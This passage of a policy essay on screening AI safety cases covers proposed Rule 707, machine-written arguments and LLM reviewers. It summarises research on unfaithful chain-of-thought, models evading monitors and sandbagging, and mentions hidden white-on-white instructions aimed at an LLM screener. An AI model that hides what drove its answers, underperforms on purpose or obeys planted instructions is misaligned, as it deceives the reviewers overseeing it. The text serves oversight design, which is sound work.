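American judges have been discussing machine outputs offered without an expert witness for several years, and the federal judiciary published a draft rule on them in August 2025. Proposed Rule 707, in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, would require such "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's four conditions for expert testimony if it "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers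 and scales.

The committee wanted to close a loophole, which its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in his report to the judiciary's Standing Committee (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when a party submits the output directly, or through someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The party can certify that the output is authentic, but an authentic output may still be wrong. The committee also doubted that the hearsay rule would help, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who does look to the hearsay rule for a solution, points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that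 ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026)).

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Furman. The American Association for Justice argued that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit (National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Her wording would also suit a safety review because it separates Model M's rating from its score.

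Other critics objected that a party would often need to pay an expert to analyse the system, which would favour rich litigants. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings on training data, validation and error rates, and notes that companies are reluctant to reveal how their tools work.

The Department of Justice thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already deal with such evidence. In a 13-page letter, it predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". According to testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), parties were unlikely to offer AI conclusions without an expert. The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union replied that parties were already doing so, especially in criminal cases.

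Becker, a Florida lawyer, rejects the premise of the rule in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), arguing that AI outputs are neither testimony nor human opinion, so the rules for experts do not fit them. That may be a good point about evidence law, but it would not help a developer, because a safety reviewer who relies on the word "low" needs a reason to believe it, whether or not the word expresses an opinion.

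The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence. In a later draft, the committee denied any such intention and made it harder to offer machine evidence without an expert.

The rule is still a draft. On 2 May 2025, the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the Standing Committee agreed in June. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. On 7 May, the advisory committee revised the text but decided to let technology experts examine it before any new round of comment. National Law Review attributes this decision to the Standing Committee, which met in early June. The judiciary's own account, U.S. Courts (2026), lists the rule only as one the advisory committee was still considering.

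The expert panels met in Boston on 15 October and struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years from taking effect.

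The revised draft is more useful to a safety reviewer than the published one. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Only "in exceptional circumstances" could a court rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note lists what a judge would usually consider:

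- whether the training data represent the people or situations in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works.

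The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. A court should usually find such a system's reliability unproven, but Furman's committee would let a party overcome this if an expert explained how the system was trained and showed, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

Most of these questions belong in substantive assessment, like the rest of the American test for experts. A screener can borrow a simpler test from the published text, based on how the court would treat the same evidence if a witness had given it. If a person told the screener that Model M's intrusion risk was low, the screener would ask why, and should do the same when the program gives that rating. This avoids the argument over definitions that has held up Rule 707, since the screener does not have to decide whether the program counts as AI.

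### Reasons written to order

A machine-written argument has the opposite problem from a bare rating, because it can contain as many reasons as anyone wants. Here are two arguments about Model M, both invented, that a language model could write in seconds:

> Model M failed 37 of 40 tasks built from real intrusions. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so a system that fails this often would almost certainly be stopped before the end.

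> Without help, Model M solved 3 of 40 tasks built from real intrusions. An attacker can try thousands of companies and needs to get into only one, so a system that sometimes succeeds is dangerous.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, but both name their evidence and supply a warrant, so both could pass the structural test. People can also argue for a conclusion they have been assigned, as barristers do. But that takes time and skill, and an engineer who thinks the model is dangerous may refuse to argue that it is safe.

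Victims of a factory explosion in Texas sued the manufacturer 3M, whose expert witness used ChatGPT to help prepare his report. One of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). The victims' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report. Whatever the share, the prompt fixed the conclusion before the model had produced any reasons for it, and a reader who saw only the finished report could not have known this.

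When machines can easily generate reasons, a screener can infer less from their presence. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 arguments, half of them sound, meaning that their evidence and reasoning justify their conclusions. If 95% of the sound arguments and 40% of the unsound ones pass the screen, 95 sound and 40 unsound arguments get through. The probability that a passing argument is sound is therefore 95/135, or about 70%. If language models raise the share of unsound arguments that pass to 90%, this probability falls to 95/185, or about 51%, barely above the 50% before screening.

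A developer whose unsound argument has a 40% chance of passing could ask a language model for five versions and check each against the published criteria before choosing one. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 92%. Versions by the same model would tend to share faults, lowering that chance, but the developer could also tell the model which faults to fix. These numbers are invented, but a pass rate could plausibly rise this much.

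When machines make arguments easy to produce, the mix of sound and unsound arguments that reviewers receive may also change. If only one in five is sound, and screening passes 95% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones, an argument that passes has about a 21% chance of being sound.

The screen would also save less work. It stops 65 of the 200 arguments at the original pass rates, but only 15 at the higher rate. Substantive reviewers would have to read 50 more unsound arguments, all of which look reasonable.

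A screen can still serve its main purpose, which is to make sure that the substantive reviewer has something to examine. Both arguments about Model M let a reviewer ask how many companies an attacker could really try, or whether a failed attempt would alert the victim. But language models remove a side benefit of screening. Before them, an author who could write a coherent argument had probably thought about the problem, so reviewers could treat good reasoning as a modest sign of care. They can no longer do so unless the screen includes a check that is harder to fake than prose. If checking the cited evidence rejected half of the 90 unsound arguments and none of the sound ones, the probability that a passing argument is sound would recover to about 68%.

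### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A separate difficulty arises when a model reaches a conclusion itself and then gives reasons for it. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is different from soundness, since a model can faithfully report a bad reason or offer a good reason that played no part in its answer.

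*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought mention hints that change their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an explanation that left out what had changed the answer.

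Models can also give misleading reasons without being given a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then asked the reverse. Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

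Other work is more encouraging about hard problems. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model has difficulty hiding its steps when it must write them out to solve a problem. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A model doesn't need to write out any steps to follow a professor's hint, so it can use the hint without mentioning it.

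Developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages may not apply to current models. A reviewer can still use the method of Arcuschin and colleagues. If the developer's language model concludes that Model M cannot carry out an intrusion, the reviewer can give it the same records and ask whether Model M can. If it then answers yes, the reasons it gave do not explain its answers.

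Unfaithful reasoning matters much less when a reader can check every step independently. Mathematicians can accept a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Similarly, if a language model had written Version C, a reviewer could still judge the argument by looking up the specialists' records, rerunning the tests and working out whether a threshold of 8 was sensible.

Whether a model wrote the argument matters more when the reader has to rely on the model's report of something. Suppose the argument contains the sentence "I read the records of all 40 tasks and found no sign that Model M held back." The value of this testimony depends on whether the model read the records and would have reported such a sign. Asking Model M whether it held back would be worse, because a model that fails tests on purpose has no reason to admit it.

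A model that writes an argument can also mislead readers by leaving evidence out. It might quote five genuine records in which Model M was confused and omit three in which Model M stopped one command short of success. A reviewer who checked each step of the argument would find no error. To find the omission, the reviewer would have to look at records that the writing model had not chosen, which is a good reason to ask for random samples, as the EU Code does.

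### Machine-generated material in real documents

In *Kohls v Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, a political satirist and a state legislator challenged a state law against deepfakes in elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a machine-drafted declaration signed by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

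Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting. He had left notes to himself to add citations, and he believed that the model had replaced these notes with invented citations. He stood by the points that the false citations were meant to support. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected version. She objected that Hancock had signed the document under penalty of perjury without checking it, which destroyed his credibility with the court. She did not criticise him for using AI in research.

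The declaration would have passed a screen that only looked for citations. The structural test requires every chain to end in evidence that a reviewer could locate, so the declaration would have failed it, but only if the screener had tried to locate the articles. Looking for them takes a few minutes and no expertise in deepfakes. A safety screener who finds an invented source might let the developer replace it, since the underlying claim could be true. But the screener should also look up every other source, because the signature is no longer evidence that anyone checked them.

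Researchers have also tested whether language models can draft safety cases. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues ran four experiments with an earlier model. They found its drafts moderately accurate and reasonable when compared with existing safety cases. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Odu, Belle and colleagues had models fill in a standard argument pattern for a particular system. The models could follow the pattern but handled some of the relationships in it poorly. Odu and colleagues concluded that models still fell short of human experts and that people should remain involved in drafting.

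Current models are much more capable and would probably do better on both tasks. But resemblance to an existing safety case is a weak sign of a good argument. A new system's safety case should differ from older ones wherever the systems differ, and a model that has learned what safety cases look like may write the usual argument anyway. A model asked to fill in the evidence in a pattern may also enter "System test report, issue 3" even if no such report exists. A screener who asks for the title, date and owner of every item would find out whether it does.

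In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the harm they cause. Some of the estimates came from human experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates with reasons, read each other's, and then revise their own. Others came from language models playing the part of experts.

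Simulated experts are cheap, and their written reasons give a reviewer something to examine. Their agreement is worth little, though, because ten characters played by one language model share its training and its mistakes. If *n* estimates are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth about 1.1. Human experts who have all read the same reports are also correlated, but usually less so.

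A developer could try to show that its simulated experts are reliable by asking them questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does with people. A language model may have seen the answers during training, so questions about later events would be a fairer test. Barrett and colleagues used both human and simulated experts, so a reader can compare the two wherever they answered the same question. A developer who reported only simulated experts would have to explain why anyone should expect them to agree with real ones.

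Anthropic's R&D Automation Index relies on many small machine judgements. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. The index therefore summarises bare outputs from models in the same family as the model whose work they were rating.

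If a developer cited such an index in a safety case, perhaps to argue that its AI is still far from automating research, a reviewer would need evidence that the models' ratings were accurate. The usual way to get this evidence is to have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

The February figure provides a little evidence about Anthropic's raters. It could not have been below 1% if they had often mistaken ordinary work for work that Claude led. If Anthropic used the same raters in both months and the work was similar, this mistake cannot explain most of the rise to 26%. But the February figure does not show how often the raters overlooked work that Claude did lead, which is the more dangerous mistake for a claim that automation is low.

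### Extra requirements for machine-generated arguments

Four further requirements could help: disclosure of machine authorship, sources that readers can find, analyses that readers can rerun, and a person who takes responsibility for the argument.

Disclosure has the most support from people who write court rules. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties who offer AI-generated evidence should disclose the system, how it was trained and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The province's attorney general has not yet approved the proposal. American officials are more doubtful. In October 2026 the US committee on civil procedure considered whether lawyers should certify their use of AI, but its agenda papers recommended against this because existing rules were enough, according to Baker Botts.

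A safety reviewer would learn little from a statement that a model wrote an argument. If most developers use language models for drafting, nearly every document will include such a statement, and a screener might unfairly distrust the developers who are most candid about it. The prompts are more informative. "Write the case that Model M is safe" and "Assess whether Model M is safe" may produce similar documents, but a reader should treat the two documents differently. A developer could tidy its prompts before disclosing them, so the screener should ask for the original log, including rejected drafts. The log would show whether the developer had asked for several versions and submitted the most persuasive.

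The easiest requirement to check is that the cited sources can be found, and this check would have exposed the problem in *Kohls v Ellison*. A real source may still not support the claim, so the screener could also ask for the page or passage behind each important claim. This would help reviewers find mismatches faster in the full review.

Rerunning an analysis is most useful for bare outputs. A developer that relies on a program's rating should keep the program, the exact version of any model it uses, the settings and the input. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the developer should also report how much the rating varies, for example if "low" becomes "high" in 3 runs out of 10. A consistent result may still be wrong, because a program that misclassifies Model M's refusals as failures will do so in every run. The developer should also keep the full output,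 because reruns may become impossible once a company withdraws the model that produced the rating.

These requirements would be just as reasonable for human authors, who can also invent sources or publish calculations that nobody can repeat. Applying the requirements to everyone would spare the screener from working out who wrote which paragraph, which is often impossible once a person has edited a machine's draft.

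Having a human take responsibility for an argument matters more when a machine wrote it, because otherwise nobody may be responsible. English courts require experts to sign a statement of truth, and Judge Provinzino relied on a similar declaration. Signers have something to lose, and reviewers can question them. But a signature does not prove that the signer has understood the document. Hancock knew his field well and still missed three false citations, and the officials who approved the Nimrod's safety case had not read it carefully.

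The screener can test whether a signer has thought through an argument by asking about one of its steps. For example, if the head of security testing had adopted a machine's draft of Version C, including its faulty warrant about models that fail most of the tasks, the screener could ask what would happen if a model solved exactly one task for each of the four steps. A signer who had thought about the warrant would see that such a model fails 36 tasks and might still get in, and would want to repair the argument. One who hadn't would probably ask the language model, which could give a confident answer either way, so a short conversation would be a better test than another written reply.

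## Where to set the threshold and who should apply it

A screener who questioned the signer about every step of an argument would be doing the full review. Screening therefore needs a short list of questions that everyone knows in advance, and a fixed response if any answer is no.

### A composite rule

The eight questions below combine requirements from the law of expert evidence, safety engineering and proposals for AI reporting. This combination is not an adopted standard.

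| Question | Response to a "no" |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the author make a claim that a result could contradict, and specify the system, use and period it covers? | Return |
| 2. Could a reviewer locate every item of evidence? | Question |
| 3. Does the author explain how each item supports the claim, unless all the intended readers would supply the same explanation? | Return if the conclusion depends on the step, otherwise a question |
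| 4. Does the author declare the assumptions? | Question |
| 5. Does the author name a result that would change the conclusion? | Question |
| 6. Does the author list the known doubts, with a reason for each one dismissed? | Question |
| 7. Does the author disclose any relevant results or documents that the argument omits? | Question |
| 8. Has someone who can answer questions taken responsibility for the argument? | Return |

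If the screener asks a question, the document keeps its place in the queue while the developer answers, perhaps for ten working days. If the screener returns the document, it loses its place and goes back with a list of what is missing. The screener should also return a document that raises four or more questions at once, because a reviewer could hardly begin. The screener should refuse a document only if the developer answers a return with another bare assertion, and the developer should be able to appeal to someone else.

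A screener would ask the developer three questions about Version C, the fullest account of the invented Model M, because the developer has not identified the specialists' records by title, date and owner, addressed any known doubts, or disclosed whether it ran other tests. The screener would return Versions A and B because neither gives a warrant.

For question 6, a screener could borrow from *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposed format for recording doubts about a safety argument. Each card gives the rationale for a doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. The rationale matters most when an author dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check why the author dismissed it.

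### How strict the screen should be

Screeners can apply the same eight questions leniently or harshly. A lenient screener would accept "the low score shows that the model lacks the ability" as an answer to question 3, and substantive reviewers might then spend weeks checking whether the tasks were hard. A harsh screener would judge whether the explanation is convincing, which is a substantive assessment that the screener may lack the expertise and time to make. A developer that failed this screen would believe that it had failed only a check of its paperwork.

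Screeners can notice this drift by asking what would satisfy the objection. The developer should be able to answer any screening objection by writing something down, even if it can only relabel a claim as an assumption. An objection that only a new experiment could answer, such as "40 tasks are too few", belongs in the full review.

A simple model shows what strictness costs. Call a submission deficient if it lacks reasons that a reviewer could assess, whether or not its conclusion is true. A screen saves more effort than it uses when

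*b* · *d* · *R* > *s* + (1 − *b*) · *f* · *D*

where

- *b* is the share of submissions that are deficient;
- *d* is the share of deficient submissions that the screen catches;
- *R* is the review effort saved by catching one;
- *s* is the cost of screening one submission;
- *f* is the share of adequate submissions that the screener wrongly returns;
- *D* is the cost of each wrongful return.

The left side is the average effort the screen saves per submission, and the right side is the average effort it adds. This example sets *R* to the four person-months that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports. The other inputs are invented: *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.8, *s* = 0.1, *f* = 0.05 and *D* = 0.5, with *s* and *D* in person-months. The screen then saves 0.96 person-months per submission and adds about 0.12. It would break even if only about 4% of submissions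 were deficient.

A stricter screen catches more deficient documents, but it takes longer and returns more adequate ones. The next table keeps *b*, *R* and *D* the same and compares three levels of strictness, again with invented numbers:

| What the screener checks | *d* | *s* | *f* | Effort saved | Cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every box contains some text | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
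| The eight questions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The reasons are convincing | 0.95 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0 |

The harshest screen saves nothing because the screener spends a month on every document and still returns two adequate ones in five.

These figures unrealistically assume that returned documents are never resubmitted. The FDA eventually accepted 21 of 25 high-risk device applications that it had first turned away. If the same share (84%) of deficient safety cases came back repaired and went on to full review, the eight questions would save only about 0.15 person-months per submission. Screening the repaired documents again would raise the time spent on screening to about 0.14 person-months per submission, nearly as much as the screen would save.

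However, a repaired document should be quicker to review. DeepMind's reviewers, for instance, would not have had to model the system themselves. If repairs cut one person-month from each later review, the saving would rise to about 0.36.

*R* may also be too high, because an experienced reviewer who finds no reasoning in the first week can stop there even without a formal screen.

The model leaves out harm from delay, such as when a wrongful return holds up an AI system with better safeguards than the one already in use. It also leaves out the risk that reviewers will read less carefully because a document has passed a screen. They may then approve a dangerous system, and no saving in person-months would make up for that. The model also omits a benefit of screening, which is that developers may find weaknesses in their own systems while writing out their reasons.

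Nobody appears to have measured *b*, *d* or *f* for AI safety cases. A regulator could estimate them by sending a random sample of submissions to full review, regardless of what the screener decided, and not telling the reviewers about the decision.

### Objections to screening

Critics argue that checklists reward form. The Nimrod's safety case had most of the expected parts, and an author could satisfy question 6 by inventing three weak doubts and refuting them. *Defeater Cards* warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and notes that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. A screener can make this harder by asking who raised each doubt and by putting one unscripted question to the person responsible, though a determined author could still pass the screening.

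But form can also distract reviewers who have no checklist. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) repeats a warning from Kelly, whose four-step review method ends with criticism of the argument, that reviewers who have to extract an argument from a huge document may settle for a superficial review of its presentation.

According to Yu and colleagues, a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents. Requiring reasons could make safety cases even longer. To limit the reading, the screener can read only a short map of the argument, perhaps two pages, that lists each claim, its evidence and the warrant, with page references. Warrants can be short. Version C answers most of the eight questions in fewer than 200 words. The argument might look tidier in the map than in the full document, so the screener should check a few of the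 page references.

A strict screen may also discourage publication, because a developer that publishes nothing cannot fail it. This is a serious objection where publication is voluntary. A screener should apply the screen only to documents that someone will use to make a decision, such as whether to release a model, and not to research papers. Even then, the screen works only if submitting nothing is worse for the developer than having a document returned. A screener without the legal power to ensure that would do better to publish its questions and the developer's answers than to return documents.

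Finally, a developer may advertise a pass as approval. Registration under California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, could easily be misread in a similar way. The law requires auditors to display their state registration number on all advertising for the audits it covers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The number only identifies the auditor, but a customer could mistake it for the state's endorsement of the auditor's work, or even of the AI system.

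The screener can reduce this risk by calling the outcome "admitted to review" instead of "passed", and by stating in the notice that nobody has yet judged the conclusion. A regulator could also forbid developers from mentioning the outcome in marketing. The outcome should have no legal value. In California, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, and a similar benefit for passing a screen would give developers a strong reason to treat admission as a judgment on the conclusion.

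### Who should screen

A colleague of the author can screen a document quickly and see all the confidential material. Their screen is a useful rehearsal, but they work for the company that wants the document to pass. The substantive reviewers know the subject best, but they may start the full review during the screen, or return documents to reduce their own workload.

A public regulator would be more independent. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from a British parliamentary committee, recommended creating one, separate from the AI Security Institute. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and that the regulator could require independent verification and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide which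 risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from the institute.

The two stages of review would fit this division well. The regulator's staff could check whether a developer has given reasons, and the institute's specialists could help judge them, though the committee does not propose this. Australia's government announced a similar division in the same month, with a regulator to enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute to supply expertise. The government has not published draft legislation, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it has yet to define which companies and models the rules would cover.

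In the United States, private auditors are more likely to do the work. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The White House accord also promises external auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no detailed standards for what they must test. California does not require developers to obtain an audit, but from January 2029 anyone who audits the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law will have to register. The governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

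California's independence rules for auditors would also suit screeners. Auditors may not work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The rule about earlier work suggests how much help a screener can give. A screener can ask for a missing warrant, but a screener who drafts it should hand the document to someone else to screen.

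The best screener is probably a generalist employed by the body that will make the decision. A generalist can see when an explanation is missing and is less tempted than a specialist to dispute the explanations given. The notes from the review of DeepMind's case suggest that experience still helps, so the generalist should be able to consult a specialist for an hour or two.

### Language models as reviewers

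A language model could apply the questions far more cheaply than a person. Yu and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on four published assurance cases drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, including cases for part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, an instant messaging server, and an infusion pump that lets patients control their own pain relief.

The researchers converted the diagrams to text and asked each model to review every case under each of the four steps in Kelly's method. They gave the instructions in three ways: a plain request, a request with step-by-step guidance, and the guidance plus an example of a human review. They ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews.

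The models graded the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their individual grades matched about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Their average grades still all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, which made the models seem to agree that the cases were mediocre.

One of the researchers then rated the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst. The table gives the average of all three ratings for the simplest and fullest instructions, then usefulness alone for two of the steps:

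| Model | All ratings, plain request | All ratings, guidance and example | Usefulness on well-formedness, guidance and example | Usefulness on expressive sufficiency, guidance and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.90 |

DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. For instance, it found no support for the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion, the delivery of too much of the drug. Gemini found the same gap but wrongly reported another for underinfusion, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models missed some unsupported claims and some duplicate labels.

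The models were generally most useful for checking whether a safety case was well formed, but screeners need them least for this because ordinary software can find every duplicate label and unsupported claim in a properly encoded diagram. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that existing tools already check structure but offer little help with content and evidence.

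The models had more trouble with expressive sufficiency, which is closer to the question about warrants. They often objected to references to outside documents that the researchers had not been able to give them. A screener could avoid some of these false alarms by supplying the documents.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could help human reviewers but not replace them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate how much a model could help a reviewer today. The study also had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so it can't be used to estimate *d* or *f* for the cost model. A regulator could make such a list by deleting some of the warrants from good safety cases, then count how many of those gaps a model reports and how many false alarms it raises. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*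 (2026) studies a related task, in which models infer missing links between the parts of an assurance case.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, are more sceptical. The two NASA researchers surveyed 14 works and found that none showed that language models were effective for this purpose. Some tested models on notation that online manuals explain, and others asked models to reproduce small academic examples that might have been in their training data. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that automation would save much, because the hard part is thinking, and supervising a machine's review is a different task that people may do badly. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

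A newer test shows how much human experts disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 machine-written doubts about a car's cruise control and a system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each doubt from 0 to 2 on its account of what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered.

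The experts agreed most on "where", with a kappa of 0.44 for the car and 0.33 for the collider. On "why", kappa was only −0.02 for the car and 0.15 for the collider. For the car, they gave the same "why" score 56% of the time, while about 57% would be expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the scores, and its average F1 score was 0.84. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. But the program learned from doubts the experts had agreed on, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would predict scores for contested ones.

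The experts' scores matter more for screening than the program's. Two people can agree fairly often on whether an author has pointed to a specific claim, but hardly at all on whether the reason given is good. This supports screening documents for what they contain and leaving quality to a longer review. But even the higher agreement score, 0.44, is only moderate, so a regulator should have two people screen the same documents during a trial period and reword the questions they answer differently.

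### Writers who optimise for the screen

An author can use a language model to check a draft against the eight questions and revise it until it passes. This improves the document when the author adds a missing assumption, but it does harm when the author changes the text without doing the work needed to support it. For example, if the check flagged Version B for lacking a warrant, the developer could add, "These tasks represent real intrusions, so a model that fails them lacks the ability." Version B might then pass, although nobody had compared the tasks with any intrusion.

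The cost model is a poor guide here. Suppose an automated screen takes 0.001 person-months per document, and authors have learned to satisfy it so well that it catches only one deficient document in ten. With the other inputs unchanged, it would still save 0.12 person-months per submission and add only about 0.02. The screen would look worthwhile, but 27 of every 100 submissions would be deficient documents that had passed. The main danger would be false reassurance, which the model leaves out.

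Keeping the screening model secret would not help much. Honest authors need to know what the screener checks for, and dishonest ones could practise on similar models. Requiring several models to approve each document would make it harder to tailor a document to just one. But if the models disagreed as much as those in Yu and colleagues' experiment, this rule would also send back many good documents almost at random.

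It would be safer to let only a person admit or return a document, while ordinary software checks the structure and a language model suggests questions. An author would then gain little by getting a document past the model, and a false alarm would take a few minutes of the screener's time instead of causing a wrongful return. The screener should also look for hidden text, such as an instruction to the model in white letters on a white page.

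When a developer resubmits a returned document, the screener should ask them to mark each change and identify the work that supports it. If the developer of Model M had added only the sentence about representative tasks, the screener could ask who compared the tasks with real intrusions, when, and where the record is.
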